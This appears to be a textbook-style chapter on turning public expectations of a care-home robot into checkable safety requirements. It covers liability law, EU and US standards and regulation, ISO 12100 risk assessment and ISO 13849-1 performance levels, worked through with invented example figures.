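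Only some of this carries over to the care-home robot. A resident would compare it with a carer, not with her own driving, so illusory superiority should matter less. National statistics give the risk from human drivers, but few homes probably know how often staff scald someone with tea. A passenger can also refuse to get into a self-driving car, while a resident may have to share her corridor with a robot she didn't choose. Residents probably want the robot to be safer than a person doing the same job, but "four times safer" has no support as a design target. The manufacturer could get a better figure by repeating the experiment with scenarios in which a carer or a robot causes bruises, burns or broken hips.

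A single average would also miss how injuries are distributed, which matters to the public. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a scenario in which self-driving cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all the remaining deaths follow one pattern. The public would probably not accept that. The same could happen in a care home. Suppose 10 of its 40 residents use walking frames, and staff carrying drinks accidentally injure four residents a year, one of them a frame user. If a robot took over and injured two a year, both frame users, injuries would halve overall but double for people with frames. The requirement therefore needs a separate limit for them. One home would take many years to collect enough incidents to check that limit, so the manufacturer would have to pool records from many homes.

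### Feeling safe and being safe

Researchers usually measure perceived safety with questionnaires, in which people rate how they feel near a robot on scales such as anxious to relaxed. Some also record heart rate or how far people stay from the robot. To find out when people's feelings don't match the physical risk, researchers have to hold the risk constant and change something else.

In a second study, Liu and colleagues asked 292 students at a Chinese university to imagine a taxi ride, either with a human driver or in a self-driving car. Both groups were told that the driving was as safe as the average human's. The students rated their fear, their trust and how acceptable they found the risk, each on a ten-point scale. They accepted the risk of the self-driving car less readily, and lower trust, not stronger fear, accounted for the difference. The result depends on answers about an imaginary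 ride, and the questions about trust and acceptable risk are similar enough that the answers would probably move together anyway. Still, the students did not fully believe that the two rides were equally safe, and people in a care home may react the same way to a robot's test certificate.

Publicity can also make people's feelings about robots a poor guide to physical risk, because a video can frighten viewers without showing how often such incidents happen. Mint described two widely shared mishaps with humanoid robots in 2026, in which one robot danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Manufacturers told the paper that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. That offers limited reassurance, because few of these machines have worked close to people.

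The opposite error is more dangerous, because a resident who feels completely safe may lean on the robot like a walking frame and fall when it drives off. Fear can also cause physical harm, since a startled resident may step back and lose her balance. The manufacturer therefore has to measure perceived safety even if it cares only about injuries. Most of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) dealt with physical safety, but the work on ethics and society suggests that trust and perceived safety matter too.

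### What the law entitles people to expect

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. In May, *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 to 8 December.

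Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards in the context of the new Directive* explains that a product is judged by the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, and that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A court does not base that standard on what this particular resident hoped for or what 59% of people told a pollster. A robot that crushes a visiting child's fingers would still be defective if it carried a sticker saying "keep children away".

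Courts must consider all the circumstances. Those on the European Union's list that matter for the care-home robot include reasonably foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning after sale, and the specific needs of the intended users. A robot for frail residents therefore has to be safe for them, even if the same machine would be acceptable in an office. The sale of a better model does not by itself make an older one defective.

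The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage, but the directive eases this burden in several situations. For instance, the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions, which gives it a reason to record what the robot was doing.

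The public's expectations go beyond what the directive covers. It provides compensation for physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a resident who was only frightened has no claim under it. It also does not compensate residents for seeing less of their carers, which was the most common worry in the British survey.

US state courts use two main tests for a defective design, sometimes together. Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works well for a ladder, which most people have used, but an ordinary consumer may have no settled idea of how safe a care-home robot should be. Some courts therefore apply it only to products that people can judge from everyday experience.

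The *risk-utility test* is whether the risks of a design outweigh its benefits, and usually whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a soft cover for the robot's arm costs $300 and cuts the chance that the arm breaks someone's hip during the robot's lifetime from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000. If a broken hip costs $100,000, the cover prevents an expected $400 of harm, so leaving it off looks unreasonable. A jury need not calculate this way, and it may object to putting a dollar value on an injury. But the test gives an engineer more guidance, because she can use it to compare two designs before anyone gets hurt.

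### Ethical hazards

People want protection from some harms that are neither injuries nor legal defects. The British standard BS 8611 calls the sources of such harm ethical hazards, and designers assess them much as they would a physical hazard such as a hot surface. According to IBTimes UK's *British Standards Institution releases official robot guidelines aimed at keeping humans safe*, the first edition covered deception, emotional bonds between robots and their owners, and psychological hazards such as fear and stress.

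A robot in a care home could deceive residents. If it asks "How are you feeling?" in a warm voice, a resident with dementia may believe that it cares about her and be distressed when the home replaces it. She meets it every day, so her exposure is high. The designer could give the robot a plainer voice and have it say regularly that it is a machine. After a month, an interviewer could ask residents what they think the robot is and whether they believe it worries about them.

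The same method works for loss of dignity and for over-trust, which means relying on a robot for more than it can do. A robot that rolls into a bedroom while a resident is undressing harms her dignity without touching her. The manufacturer can require the robot to announce itself and wait outside until someone invites it in, and a tester can check that it does. Leaning on the robot is a form of over-trust, so the manufacturer could make the top too low to hold comfortably and require the wheels to stay locked while anyone presses down on it.

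Two assessors using this approach may rate the same hazard differently because dignity, unlike the distance a robot rolls, has no agreed unit of measurement. An absolute rule doesn't help either. IBTimes UK says the guidance advises that robots cannot be capable of deception, but almost any speaking machine could mislead someone with dementia. The designer still has to decide, preferably with residents and their families, how much confusion is tolerable and for whom.

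### Expectations that come from fiction

An engineer might object that public expectations are a poor basis for requirements because the public learned about robots from films and novels. Murphy and Woods, whose alternative laws appeared earlier, also thought that Asimov's stories had shaped what people expect of robots. Polling offers some support for this. TechRadar's *Ask people if they want to be cared for by a robot* reports that 46% of UK adults in Hexagon's poll would find a robot colleague frightening, and suggests that science fiction may be part of the reason. Workplace Insight's *The British seem more worried about robots than anybody else* reports that in the same poll, 52% of UK adults worried that something might go wrong when they interacted with a robot, compared with 42% globally. Only 30% of people in the UK had seen or used a robot in real life, compared with 75% in China.

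Familiarity may well reduce fear, but countries differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show what fiction contributes. The most direct figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), in which only 8% of US adults named robots or science fiction as the first technology that came to mind when they thought about AI, while 29% named chatbots. Pew surveyed 5,119 people about AI in general, so even this figure tells us little about how they picture a robot in a care home.

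The public's worries about robots are mostly realistic. TechIntelPro's *Hexagon study reveals global divide in attitudes toward robotics* reports that 51% named hacking or misuse as a concern and 41% named physical harm or malfunction, ahead of robots going rogue. A heavy machine could, for example, knock over an elderly person.

Unrealistic expectations are still worth collecting because they affect what people do. A resident who has seen film robots catch falling people may take a risk on the stairs because the care-home robot is nearby. Her behaviour counts as reasonably foreseeable misuse, even though her belief is false. The manufacturer doesn't have to make the robot catch her, but it does have to make clear to her that the robot won't, and check that she has understood.

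### From expectation to requirement

The table turns each of five expectations for the care-home robot into a requirement that a person can check. The figures are invented to show the form.

| What people expect | Problem with the wording | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It never hurts anyone" | Every moving robot has some residual risk | Contact force stays below a set limit for frail people; injuries per 10,000 deliveries are no higher than with staff, overall and for frame users | Collisions with a force sensor before sale; pooled incident records afterwards |
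| "It stops when I say so" | Braking takes distance, and microphones miss quiet voices | A stop button halts it within 0.5 m from 1.0 m/s with a 2 kg load; a spoken "stop" works in at least 95 of 100 trials in dining-room noise | Tape measure; recordings of residents' voices, including slurred speech |
| "It does not startle me" | People differ in hearing, sight and nerves | It gives a soft signal at least 3 seconds before reaching anyone; residents flinch on at most 1 pass in 50 | Stopwatch; two observers score video from a trial with consenting residents |
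| "Someone answers for it" | Several companies may share the work | A label names one company, which replies within a working day and can produce the robot's log | An assessor stages an incident, calls the company and asks for the log |
| "People still look after me" | The manufacturer does not control staffing | The home keeps staff time with each resident at least at its earlier level | Records from before and after the robot arrives |

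No moving robot can meet the first expectation, so the honest replacement is to tell residents and families that the robot could hurt someone, how this could happen, and what limits the manufacturer has set. Some families may then refuse the robot, and they should be free to do so.

"It stops when I say so" needs separate requirements for a button and a voice command, because the voice command is slower and less reliable. If the button takes 0.1 seconds to act and the robot brakes at 1.25 m/s², a robot moving at 1.0 m/s rolls 0.1 m before braking and 0.4 m while braking, which just meets the limit of 0.5 m. If the software needs a full second to recognise the word "stop", the robot rolls 1.4 m in total. Braking harder would shorten that distance, but might throw hot tea over the person in front of the robot. The voice command is still worth having for a resident who can't reach the button,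 as long as the manufacturer does not rely on it to prevent injuries.

The requirement about startling people combines a rule for the robot with a result for the residents. Checking that the signal sounds three seconds ahead is *verification*, which tests whether the robot meets its specification. Watching whether residents flinch is part of *validation*, which tests whether the specification makes the robot safe in real use. If the signal itself made people jump, the robot could pass the first check and fail the second, and the manufacturer would then have to change the specification.

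Only people can meet the expectation that "someone answers for it", but they can meet it almost as worded. European law helps by making the manufacturer liable, and also the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. But a resident's daughter shouldn't have to sue to find out why the robot hit her mother, so the table sets a one-day limit for a reply.

Only the home can meet the last expectation. If it buys the robot to cut staff, improving the arm or the brakes will not address the concern shared by 82% of people in the British survey. The manufacturer can at least put the staffing condition in the purchase agreement.

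The first requirement still lacks a contact force limit. The manufacturer could research how much force frail skin and bone can take itself, but finding a standard that already gives a limit would be quicker.

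## Finding the standards and laws that apply to a robot

A force limit from a published standard helps the manufacturer only if the standard covers its robot. A limit meant for factory workers may be too high for a resident with brittle bones, and meeting it may not count toward legal compliance. So the manufacturer has to work out which standards and laws apply before looking up any limits.

### Start with the use, then read the scope clause

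The manufacturer begins by writing down what the robot is for, where it will work and who will be near it. The care-home robot works in corridors, dining rooms and bedrooms, with residents, staff and visitors around it. Listing what the robot is not for also helps. This robot doesn't lift people, and it doesn't diagnose or treat anyone, which keeps it out of medical-device law as long as the manufacturer doesn't claim otherwise in its sales brochure.

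European law requires much the same description. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to start their risk assessment from the limits of the machine. These limits include reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the description should also cover the child who rides on the base.

The next step is to read the scope clause of each candidate standard, the opening passage that defines what the standard covers and excludes. Publishers often show this clause for free, which is useful because the full documents are expensive. The Robot Report's *Updated ANSI/A3 standards address industrial robot safety* (2025) gives a starting price of $655 for the American standard.

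The care-home robot falls outside the industrial standard for further reasons. Part 1 also excludes hazards from the movement of a mobile platform carrying the arm, uses with hygiene requirements, and any place open to the public, to people of all ages or to adults who are not at work (ISO, 2025).

| Standard | Covers | Leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Industrial robots, as incomplete machines | Healthcare and service robots, consumer products, movement of mobile platforms | Published February 2025 |
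| ISO 10218-2:2025 | Industrial robot applications and cells | Uses outside industry | Published February 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4:2023 | Driverless industrial trucks | Written for workplaces, not for the general public | Published 2023 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots (2014 edition); service robots in personal and commercial use (revision) | Industrial and medical applications | 2014 edition published; revision a final draft in June 2026 |
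| IEC 63682 | Robots for "household and similar use" | Unclear from the title how far "similar" extends | Draft, January 2026 |
| UL 3300 | Service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots | Industrial robots | Published, mainly for North America |
| ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 | Same as ISO 10218, which its first two parts adopt | Same as ISO 10218 | First two parts published September 2025 |

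Some standards are limited by what they assume about people. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, assessed two cleaning robots and a library assistant in public places. They point out that most available safety standards assume healthy working adults who have learned the risks of their workplace. Children and elderly people may not know the risks or be able to get out of the way. The project's safety experts had to adapt industrial test procedures because no accepted standard existed for mature service robots in everyday public places.

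ISO 13482 is the best match for the care-home robot. ISO says the revision covers service robots in personal and commercial use, including the conditions for physical contact with people. Judging by the contents list of ISO's 2024 voting draft, it also covers several items in the table of expectations, such as mental stress, people's awareness of the robot and stability while carrying loads. The draft can still change, and ISO warns on its cover that nobody may call it an International Standard before publication. The manufacturer can use the draft to plan its design, but a certificate "to the new ISO 13482" would be premature until ISO publishes the standard.

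The title of IEC 63682 comes from BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026), the British draft for comment. A care home may or may not count as "similar" to a household, so the manufacturer should check the final scope clause before relying on the standard.

### The Machinery Regulation

A manufacturer has to find the laws that apply to a robot as well as the standards. In the European Union, the main law is the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Robots already on the market by then can stay on sale if they comply with the Directive, but any robot that reaches the market later must meet the Regulation, even if it is the same model.

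The Regulation sets essential health and safety requirements, which are broad duties such as eliminating hazards or, where that is impossible, minimising the risks. It leaves most of the numbers to standards. If the state of the art doesn't let a manufacturer fully meet an objective, the Regulation, unlike Asimov's First Law, requires the manufacturer only to get as close as possible.

A company still has these duties if it calls its robot a prototype. The European Union exempts machines specially designed for research, but only for temporary use in laboratories, so the exemption doesn't cover a robot used in a care home with residents.

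### When an outside body has to assess the robot

Many buyers probably assume that a CE mark, the label that shows conformity with European law, means that an independent laboratory has tested the machine. Often nobody but the manufacturer has. The Regulation requires a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess machines, only in certain cases:

- Part A of Annex I lists products that always need one, such as vehicle servicing lifts.
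- Part B lists products that need one unless the manufacturer has followed harmonised standards, or specifications adopted by the European Commission, that cover all the relevant requirements. Portable chainsaws for woodworking and separately sold devices for detecting people are on this list.
- For everything else, the manufacturer carries out the assessment itself.

Neither list mentions care-home robots, so the manufacturer can normally assess this robot itself, sign the declaration of conformity and take legal responsibility for it. A family may find this odd, since the robot weighs 60 kg and works among frail people, while a chainsaw may need an independent check. The home can still ask for an outside assessment and write it into the purchase agreement. If the manufacturer used a legal procedure that requires a notified body, that body's identification number appears after the CE mark.

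Using machine learning for safety can mean that the manufacturer needs a notified body. Part A includes systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Suppose the care-home robot uses a camera and a trained neural network to detect people and trigger its protective stop. If the network keeps learning in the home, the manufacturer clearly needs a notified body for that system, though not for the rest of the robot. If the manufacturer trained the network once and then froze it, it is less clear whether a notified body is needed, because the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A cautious manufacturer could ask a notified body, or use a conventional laser scanner for the stop and use the network only for non-safety tasks such as recognising cups.

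### What changed in 2026

Until this summer, the EU's AI Act also applied directly to such a robot. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that need third-party assessment, and those products included machinery. A manufacturer would have had to satisfy two sets of rules for the same camera.

The EU amended the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation in July 2026. Under the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026), machinery moves to a different part of the AI Act's product list, whose products are mostly not directly subject to the Act. In return, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation that match those in the Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, a manufacturer can rely on standards listed under the AI Act to show that the AI part of a machine complies. The Machinery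 Regulation's starting date did not change.

According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the change was presented at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* quotes the head of the consumer organisation BEUC, who said it created "dangerous loopholes", while the technology industry group DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the exemption. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. That seems the right reading for now. BEUC could prove right if the new requirements are weaker than the old ones, but nobody can check this until the Commission publishes them.

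### What presumption of conformity gives the manufacturer

European manufacturers gain a presumption of conformity by following harmonised standards, which the European Commission lists in the EU's Official Journal. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), published in the Journal on 7 September, cites the European versions of both parts of the 2025 ISO 10218, EN ISO 10218-1:2025 and EN ISO 10218-2:2025. Hartmann and colleagues' description of the new Part 1 as an international document without the 2011 edition's link to European law is therefore out of date. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the citation had been in doubt because of an unresolved copyright question after a European Court of Justice ruling.

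However, the citation applies under the old Directive, and the same decision repeals the whole list on 20 January 2027, so under present law the presumption of conformity lasts 135 days. In January 2025 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write and revise standards for the new Regulation. *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (European Commission, 2025) sets out the scope of that request. As of early October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a list of standards under the Regulation.

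If no list arrives in time, manufacturers can still use ISO 10218 as good engineering practice, but without the presumption of conformity. The consequences would be worse for Part B products. A company that sells laser scanners for detecting people, for example, could no longer assess a new model itself, because self-assessment depends on harmonised standards or Commission specifications. Certificates that notified bodies issued under the Directive remain valid until they expire.

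Following a listed standard gives a presumption of conformity only with the legal requirements that the standard covers. The UK government (2026) explains in a notice under Britain's similar rules that a type A standard such as ISO 12100, which sets out general principles, does not give a full presumption on its own. Authorities can also challenge a presumption with evidence, and the presumption doesn't stop an injured resident from claiming compensation.

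The manufacturer of the care-home robot would look for the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 in the main list, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1586* (2023). Any presumption of conformity from that list will lapse on the same day in January. The 2024 draft of the revision has one annex relating its clauses to the Directive and another relating them to the Regulation, so its drafters evidently intended it for both laws. The revision will give no presumption until ISO and the European bodies publish it and the Commission cites it.

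### The American route

The United States has no equivalent of the CE mark, and no federal agency has to approve a robot like this one before it goes on sale. Which law applies depends largely on who might get hurt.

Workplace law protects the staff. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. A standard can help show that the industry recognised a hazard and knew how to reduce it, which is one reason the robot standards OSHA lists matter even though they are not regulations. Employers owe this duty to their employees. OSHA can investigate the home if the robot knocks over a nurse, but the duty does not directly protect residents, who are not employees.

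Consumer-product law covers products that people use at home or for personal purposes. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, can seek a recall, and companies must promptly report any defect they learn of that could create a substantial hazard. A robot sold to families in shops falls under this law. Lawyers could argue over whether the law covers a robot sold only to care homes, since residents live with it but don't buy it.

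Product liability covers anyone who gets hurt, including a resident or visiting child, under the two tests described earlier. For this robot, UL 3300 would be the obvious standard for the manufacturer to cite in its defence.

European manufacturers therefore have to document compliance before they sell, while American ones have more freedom at the start but may find out in court whether they did enough. In practice the difference is smaller, because European manufacturers also face liability claims, and American buyers and insurers can insist that manufacturers meet standards.

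### The same robot in three places

Suppose the manufacturer finds two more customers for the same 60 kg machine, a parts warehouse and a family that wants help for an elderly father.

| | Care home | Warehouse | Private home |
|---|---|---|---|
| People nearby | Frail residents, staff, visiting children | Trained adult workers | The father, relatives, children; usually no staff |
| Closest international standards | ISO 13482 | ISO 10218 for the arm, ISO 3691-4 for the moving base | ISO 13482; IEC 63682 once published |
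| Main EU safety law | Machinery Regulation | Machinery Regulation | Machinery Regulation, or radio-equipment law if it counts as a household appliance |
| Main US route | Workplace duties for staff, liability for residents, UL 3300 | Workplace duties, R15.06 | Consumer-product law, liability, UL 3300 |

The manufacturer can't reuse its care home file for the warehouse, because ISO 13482 excludes industrial applications. This is true even though the warehouse looks like the easiest case, since the people there are fit and the employer can train them. The manufacturer has to assess the arm under one standard and the base under another, and neither was written for this exact combination. The robot might tip over if the arm reaches out while the base is turning, so the manufacturer needs its own risk assessment for that hazard. In the United States, R15.08 also covers industrial mobile robots.

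If the warehouse fits a stronger gripper for 8 kg boxes and the robot then needs outriggers to stay upright, this would probably count as a *substantial modification* under EU law. A substantial modification is a change to hardware or software that the manufacturer did not foresee, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk and so requires new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties.

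In a private home, even the choice of law is uncertain. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment directive, and a robot with Wi-Fi falls under the second. A robot vacuum cleaner is plainly a household appliance, but the Regulation doesn't define the term, and a 60 kg robot with an arm that hands drinks to an elderly man might not be one. The manufacturer should settle this with the authorities or a lawyer to avoid signing a declaration under the wrong law. Whichever law applies, the man may need more protection than a care home resident, because he is just as frail and has no nurse within earshot.

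### A valid certificate for the wrong use

A manufacturer can make an expensive mistake without being dishonest. Suppose it buys the care-home robot's arm from a supplier of factory robots, and the arm has a genuine certificate to ISO 10218-1:2025. The manufacturer mounts the arm on a wheeled base, and its brochure calls the whole robot "certified to the international robot safety standard".

The certificate covers the arm as an incomplete machine for industrial use. The assessor had no reason to consider a resident with a walking frame, and the scope expressly excludes hazards from the movement of the base, which can be large. Suppose the gripper moves at 0.5 m/s when the arm is bolted to a bench. If the base drives forward at 1.0 m/s while the arm reaches in the same direction, the gripper approaches a person at 1.5 m/s. If we treat all 12 kg of the arm's moving mass as travelling at the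 gripper's speed, its kinetic energy rises ninefold, from 1.5 to 13.5 joules, and the mass of the base adds more.

The arm's certificate can still support the manufacturer's claims about the arm's brakes and controller, as long as the conditions of the original assessment hold on the moving base. But it can't show that the whole robot is safe in a care home, or give the manufacturer a presumption of conformity for hazards outside the standard's scope.

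The home's manager can catch the mistake without engineering training. She should ask which product the certificate names, which standard and edition it cites, and what use the assessor examined. Then she should read the scope clause to see whether it covers her building and residents. If the certificate names only an arm, or the scope excludes places open to the public, she needs to ask the manufacturer who assessed the complete robot and how.

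## Assessing risks and setting how reliable each safeguard must be

Because the arm's certificate doesn't cover the complete care-home robot, the manufacturer has to assess the whole machine. ISO 12100 gives the method, which starts by defining the machine's limits and continues until each risk is tolerable. Where the designers control a hazard with electronics, such as a sensor that stops the wheels, they also have to decide how often those electronics may fail.

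### Limits, hazards and estimates

A machine's limits cover its use, space and time. The care-home robot needs a certain corridor width and can't climb steps. Suppose it runs 5,000 hours a year for ten years.

The limits also include foreseeable misuse. According to ISO's practical guide to the standard, assessors should allow for people doing a task the quickest way, which may not be the way in the manual, and for their reflexes when something goes wrong. For example, a carer in a hurry may shove the robot aside by its arm, or a resident who sees a cup slipping may grab for it and put her fingers in the gripper.

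ISO calls hazard identification the most important step, because nobody can reduce a risk that they haven't noticed. The assessor goes through the robot's whole life, including the times when it isn't fetching tea:

- Delivery: two people lift the 60 kg robot out of a van, and one hurts her back.
- Setting up: a technician walks backwards in front of the robot while it maps the building.
- Daily use: the robot hits, trips or scalds someone.
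- Cleaning: the arm moves while a cleaner has her fingers in a joint.
- Repair: a technician opens the base with the battery still connected.
- Disposal: someone punctures the battery.

The assessor can start from a checklist of injuries, such as crushing and burns, and work back to what might cause each one. This is quick, but an inexperienced team may trust the checklist too much. She can also start from things that go wrong, such as a failed brake, and work forward to the injury. This finds more hazards but can take far too long. With either method, ISO recommends recording specific harms. "Robot hits a resident from behind at the dining-room door and breaks her hip" is more useful to a designer than "impact".

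Risk is hard to estimate when one hazard can cause harms of differing severity. A collision in the corridor will probably cause a bruise, could break a hip and might conceivably kill. The guide suggests estimating the risk for a range of realistic harms and using the highest result, which here comes from the broken hip. Scoring only the most likely harm would make the collision look trivial, while scoring only the worst would make almost every hazard look deadly, since, as ISO points out, even a cut can kill if it turns septic.

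The assessor then decides whether each risk is tolerable. ISO warns against looking only at the biggest risks, since a small one may have a cheap fix. For example, a rubber edge on the robot's tray would be worth fitting even if the assessor had ranked bruised elbows as a low risk.

### Why designers reduce risk in a fixed order

ISO 12100 ranks three ways of reducing risk. Designers first try to remove the hazard or make it less harmful. If that isn't enough, they add safeguards such as guards and sensors. Last, they give users information such as warnings, manuals and training.

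For the hot tea, a sealed lid on the cup is a design change, a sensor that stops the arm when the cup tilts is a safeguard, and a sticker reading "hot" is information. The lid needs no power or software, while the sensor helps only until it breaks. The sticker helps only if the resident can see it, understand it and move her hand away in time.

The measures also reduce different parts of the risk. According to ISO's guide, reducing energy mainly makes the harm less severe, while guards and sensors make it less likely but leave its severity much the same. If the scanner fails, the 60 kg robot can still hit the resident at 1.0 m/s. A lighter or slower robot would hurt her less, even if every sensor failed.

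People can also bypass a safeguard. Gauthier, Chinniah and colleagues (2021), in *Practices and needs of machinery designers and manufacturers in safety of machinery*, interviewed 17 manufacturers in Quebec and found that most worried about users doing this, partly because some safeguards make setup and maintenance harder. These manufacturers preferred fixed guards to light curtains and laser scanners, which cost more. The care-home robot can't work behind a fixed guard, so it needs sensors. If it stops every time a carer walks past, someone will eventually tape over the scanner. The manufacturer should foresee this and make unnecessary stops rare.

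After each change, the assessor repeats the steps, because a remedy can create a new hazard. A slower robot, for example, spends longer in the corridor, where people can trip over it.

### Scoring the corridor collision

Suppose the designers have made the robot as light and slow as they can accept, and still need a scanner that stops it when someone is in the way. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of control systems, has a *risk graph* for choosing the performance level that this stop must reach. The assessor imagines the robot without the stop and answers three questions. Would the injury be slight, meaning that it normally heals, or serious? Are people exposed to the hazard seldom or frequently? Could they avoid the harm? Malm, Venho-Ahonen and colleagues (2015), in *From risks to requirements*, set out the graph as a table:

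| Injury and exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, seldom exposed | a | b |
| Slight injury, frequently exposed | b | c |
| Serious injury, seldom exposed | c | d |
| Serious injury, frequently exposed | d | e |

In the corridor, a blow from the robot could knock someone down and break a bone, so the injury is serious. The robot passes people dozens of times a day, so exposure is frequent. In a similar graph in ISO's guide, the threshold is twice per shift. An able-bodied nurse who sees the robot coming can step aside, which gives PL d. A resident with a walking frame and her back to the robot can hardly avoid it, which gives PL e. The same stop function protects everyone, so the manufacturer has to build it to PL e.

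Even the nurse's score may be too lenient. In the ISO guide's graph, avoidance counts as possible only if the moving parts are slower than 0.25 m/s and the worker knows the risk, notices the danger and can react. The robot moves at 1.0 m/s, four times that limit, so on that reading the safeguard protecting the nurse also needs PL e.

Malm and colleagues report that a revision of ISO 13849-1 due in 2016 would allow assessors to lower the result by one level if the hazardous event is unlikely. The manufacturer could hardly justify that reduction here, because people step into the robot's path every day.

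A design change could legitimately lower the required level. If gearing limited the robot to 0.25 m/s, its kinetic energy would fall from 30 joules to about 1.9. If trials then showed that a push at that speed doesn't knock residents over, the injury would count as slight and the graph would give PL c. But the robot would take 160 seconds instead of 40 to travel a 40-metre corridor. The manufacturer may prefer to use the scanner and software to slow the robot only near people. That slowdown would also be a safety function, and it would itself need PL e, because the robot would hit people at full speed whenever the slowdown failed.

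### What the letters mean

The table below gives the rate of dangerous failures that corresponds to each performance level. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the robot unable to stop when it should, so a fault that stops the robot for no reason is a nuisance but doesn't count. The IEC standards grade the same reliability as a safety integrity level (SIL). The last column gives the maximum number of dangerous failures each level would allow in a year among 1,000 robots that each run for 5,000 hours.

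| PL | Dangerous failures per million hours | SIL | Most failures a year, 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | None | 500 |
| b | 3 to 10 | 1 | 50 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 1 | 15 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 2 | 5 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 |

At the upper limit of PL d, a single robot's stop would fail once in 200 years on average. That is too long to observe, so engineers calculate the rate from failure data on the robot's parts. A failed stop doesn't injure anyone by itself, but an unnoticed fault leaves the robot driving past residents without a working stop.

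Gauthier, Chinniah and colleagues cite studies from several countries in which control systems that failed or operated unintentionally caused 8% to 20% of machine accidents.

### Redundancy, self-tests and shared causes

The simplest stop has one *channel*, a chain from sensor to controller to the switch that cuts power to the wheels. If any link fails, the robot doesn't stop. *Redundancy* means adding a second channel that can stop the robot on its own. *Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that the system's own tests detect. A *common-cause failure* is a single event that disables both channels.

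Some invented figures show how these work together. Suppose each channel fails dangerously twice per million hours. With one channel, that rate falls within PL c. With two, the robot can still stop if one fails. But without self-tests, the first failure stays hidden, and the robot may be relying on one channel without anybody knowing. After 50,000 hours, each channel has about a 10% chance of having failed.

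Now suppose the robot tests both channels every morning, detects every failure and does not drive if it finds one. It would then lose its stop only if both channels failed on the same day, which would almost never happen if they failed independently. But spilled tea, a power surge or an error in shared software can disable both at once. If 10% of failures disable both, the robot loses its stop 0.2 times per million hours, which is within PL d. If the designers cut that share to 2%, by separating the cables, sealing the electronics and using two kinds of sensor, the rate falls to 0.04, which is within PL e. So once the self-tests are good, the level the stop reaches depends largely on common causes, and a third identical channel would add little.

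ISO 13849-1 also ties the levels to the structure of the system, so a low calculated failure rate isn't enough. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, explain that a single channel without monitoring can reach PL b, the next category of design can reach PL c at most, and PL d or e requires diagnostics. They also show that a weak part limits the whole system. If a stop rated PL b works in series with one rated PL c, and the designer doesn't know their actual failure rates, the combination is rated PL b at best.

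In 2026 ISO published a technical report with more flexible formulas for systems with one or two channels. According to a description of the draft, the formulas account explicitly for common-cause failures and allow for different intervals between tests, but they are based on a constant failure rate, which may not hold for a brake that wears out.

### What one score does to the cost

An assessor chooses between "avoidance possible" and "avoidance scarcely possible" in a few seconds, but the choice can greatly affect what a system costs. Malm and colleagues note that requirements that are too strict make a system expensive, while those that are too low make it unsafe. In the published summary of their work, they attribute the extra cost to additional components and validation.

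Suppose, again with invented figures, that choosing PL e over PL d adds $1,000 in parts per robot and a fixed $200,000 for design and checking. A manufacturer that sells 1,000 robots would pay an extra $1,200 per robot. One that sells only 100 would pay an extra $3,000 per robot, so it would have more reason to convince itself that PL d is enough.

At the upper limits in the table, the extra money prevents 4.5 dangerous failures a year among 1,000 robots, or 45 over ten years, at about $27,000 per failure prevented. If a broken hip costs $100,000, as in the earlier example of the soft cover, PL e pays for itself if more than about a quarter of those failures would have broken someone's hip. That share depends mostly on how soon staff notice that a robot no longer stops. The risk graph doesn't include these costs or probabilities. It assigns PL e for the resident whatever the price, which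 protects her from a manufacturer's overly optimistic calculations but doesn't show the manufacturer when the money would do more good elsewhere, such as on a softer bumper.

### Two assessors, two answers

Critics say the scores are subjective, and experiments support this. Gauthier, Chinniah and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Assessment in Safety of Machinery*, asked 25 practitioners to rate four hazardous situations on several published scales. On average, 83% chose the same level of severity, but only 49% chose the same level of probability. Better wording may not be enough to fix this, since agreement was 46% on the one probability scale that the researchers considered free of flaws.

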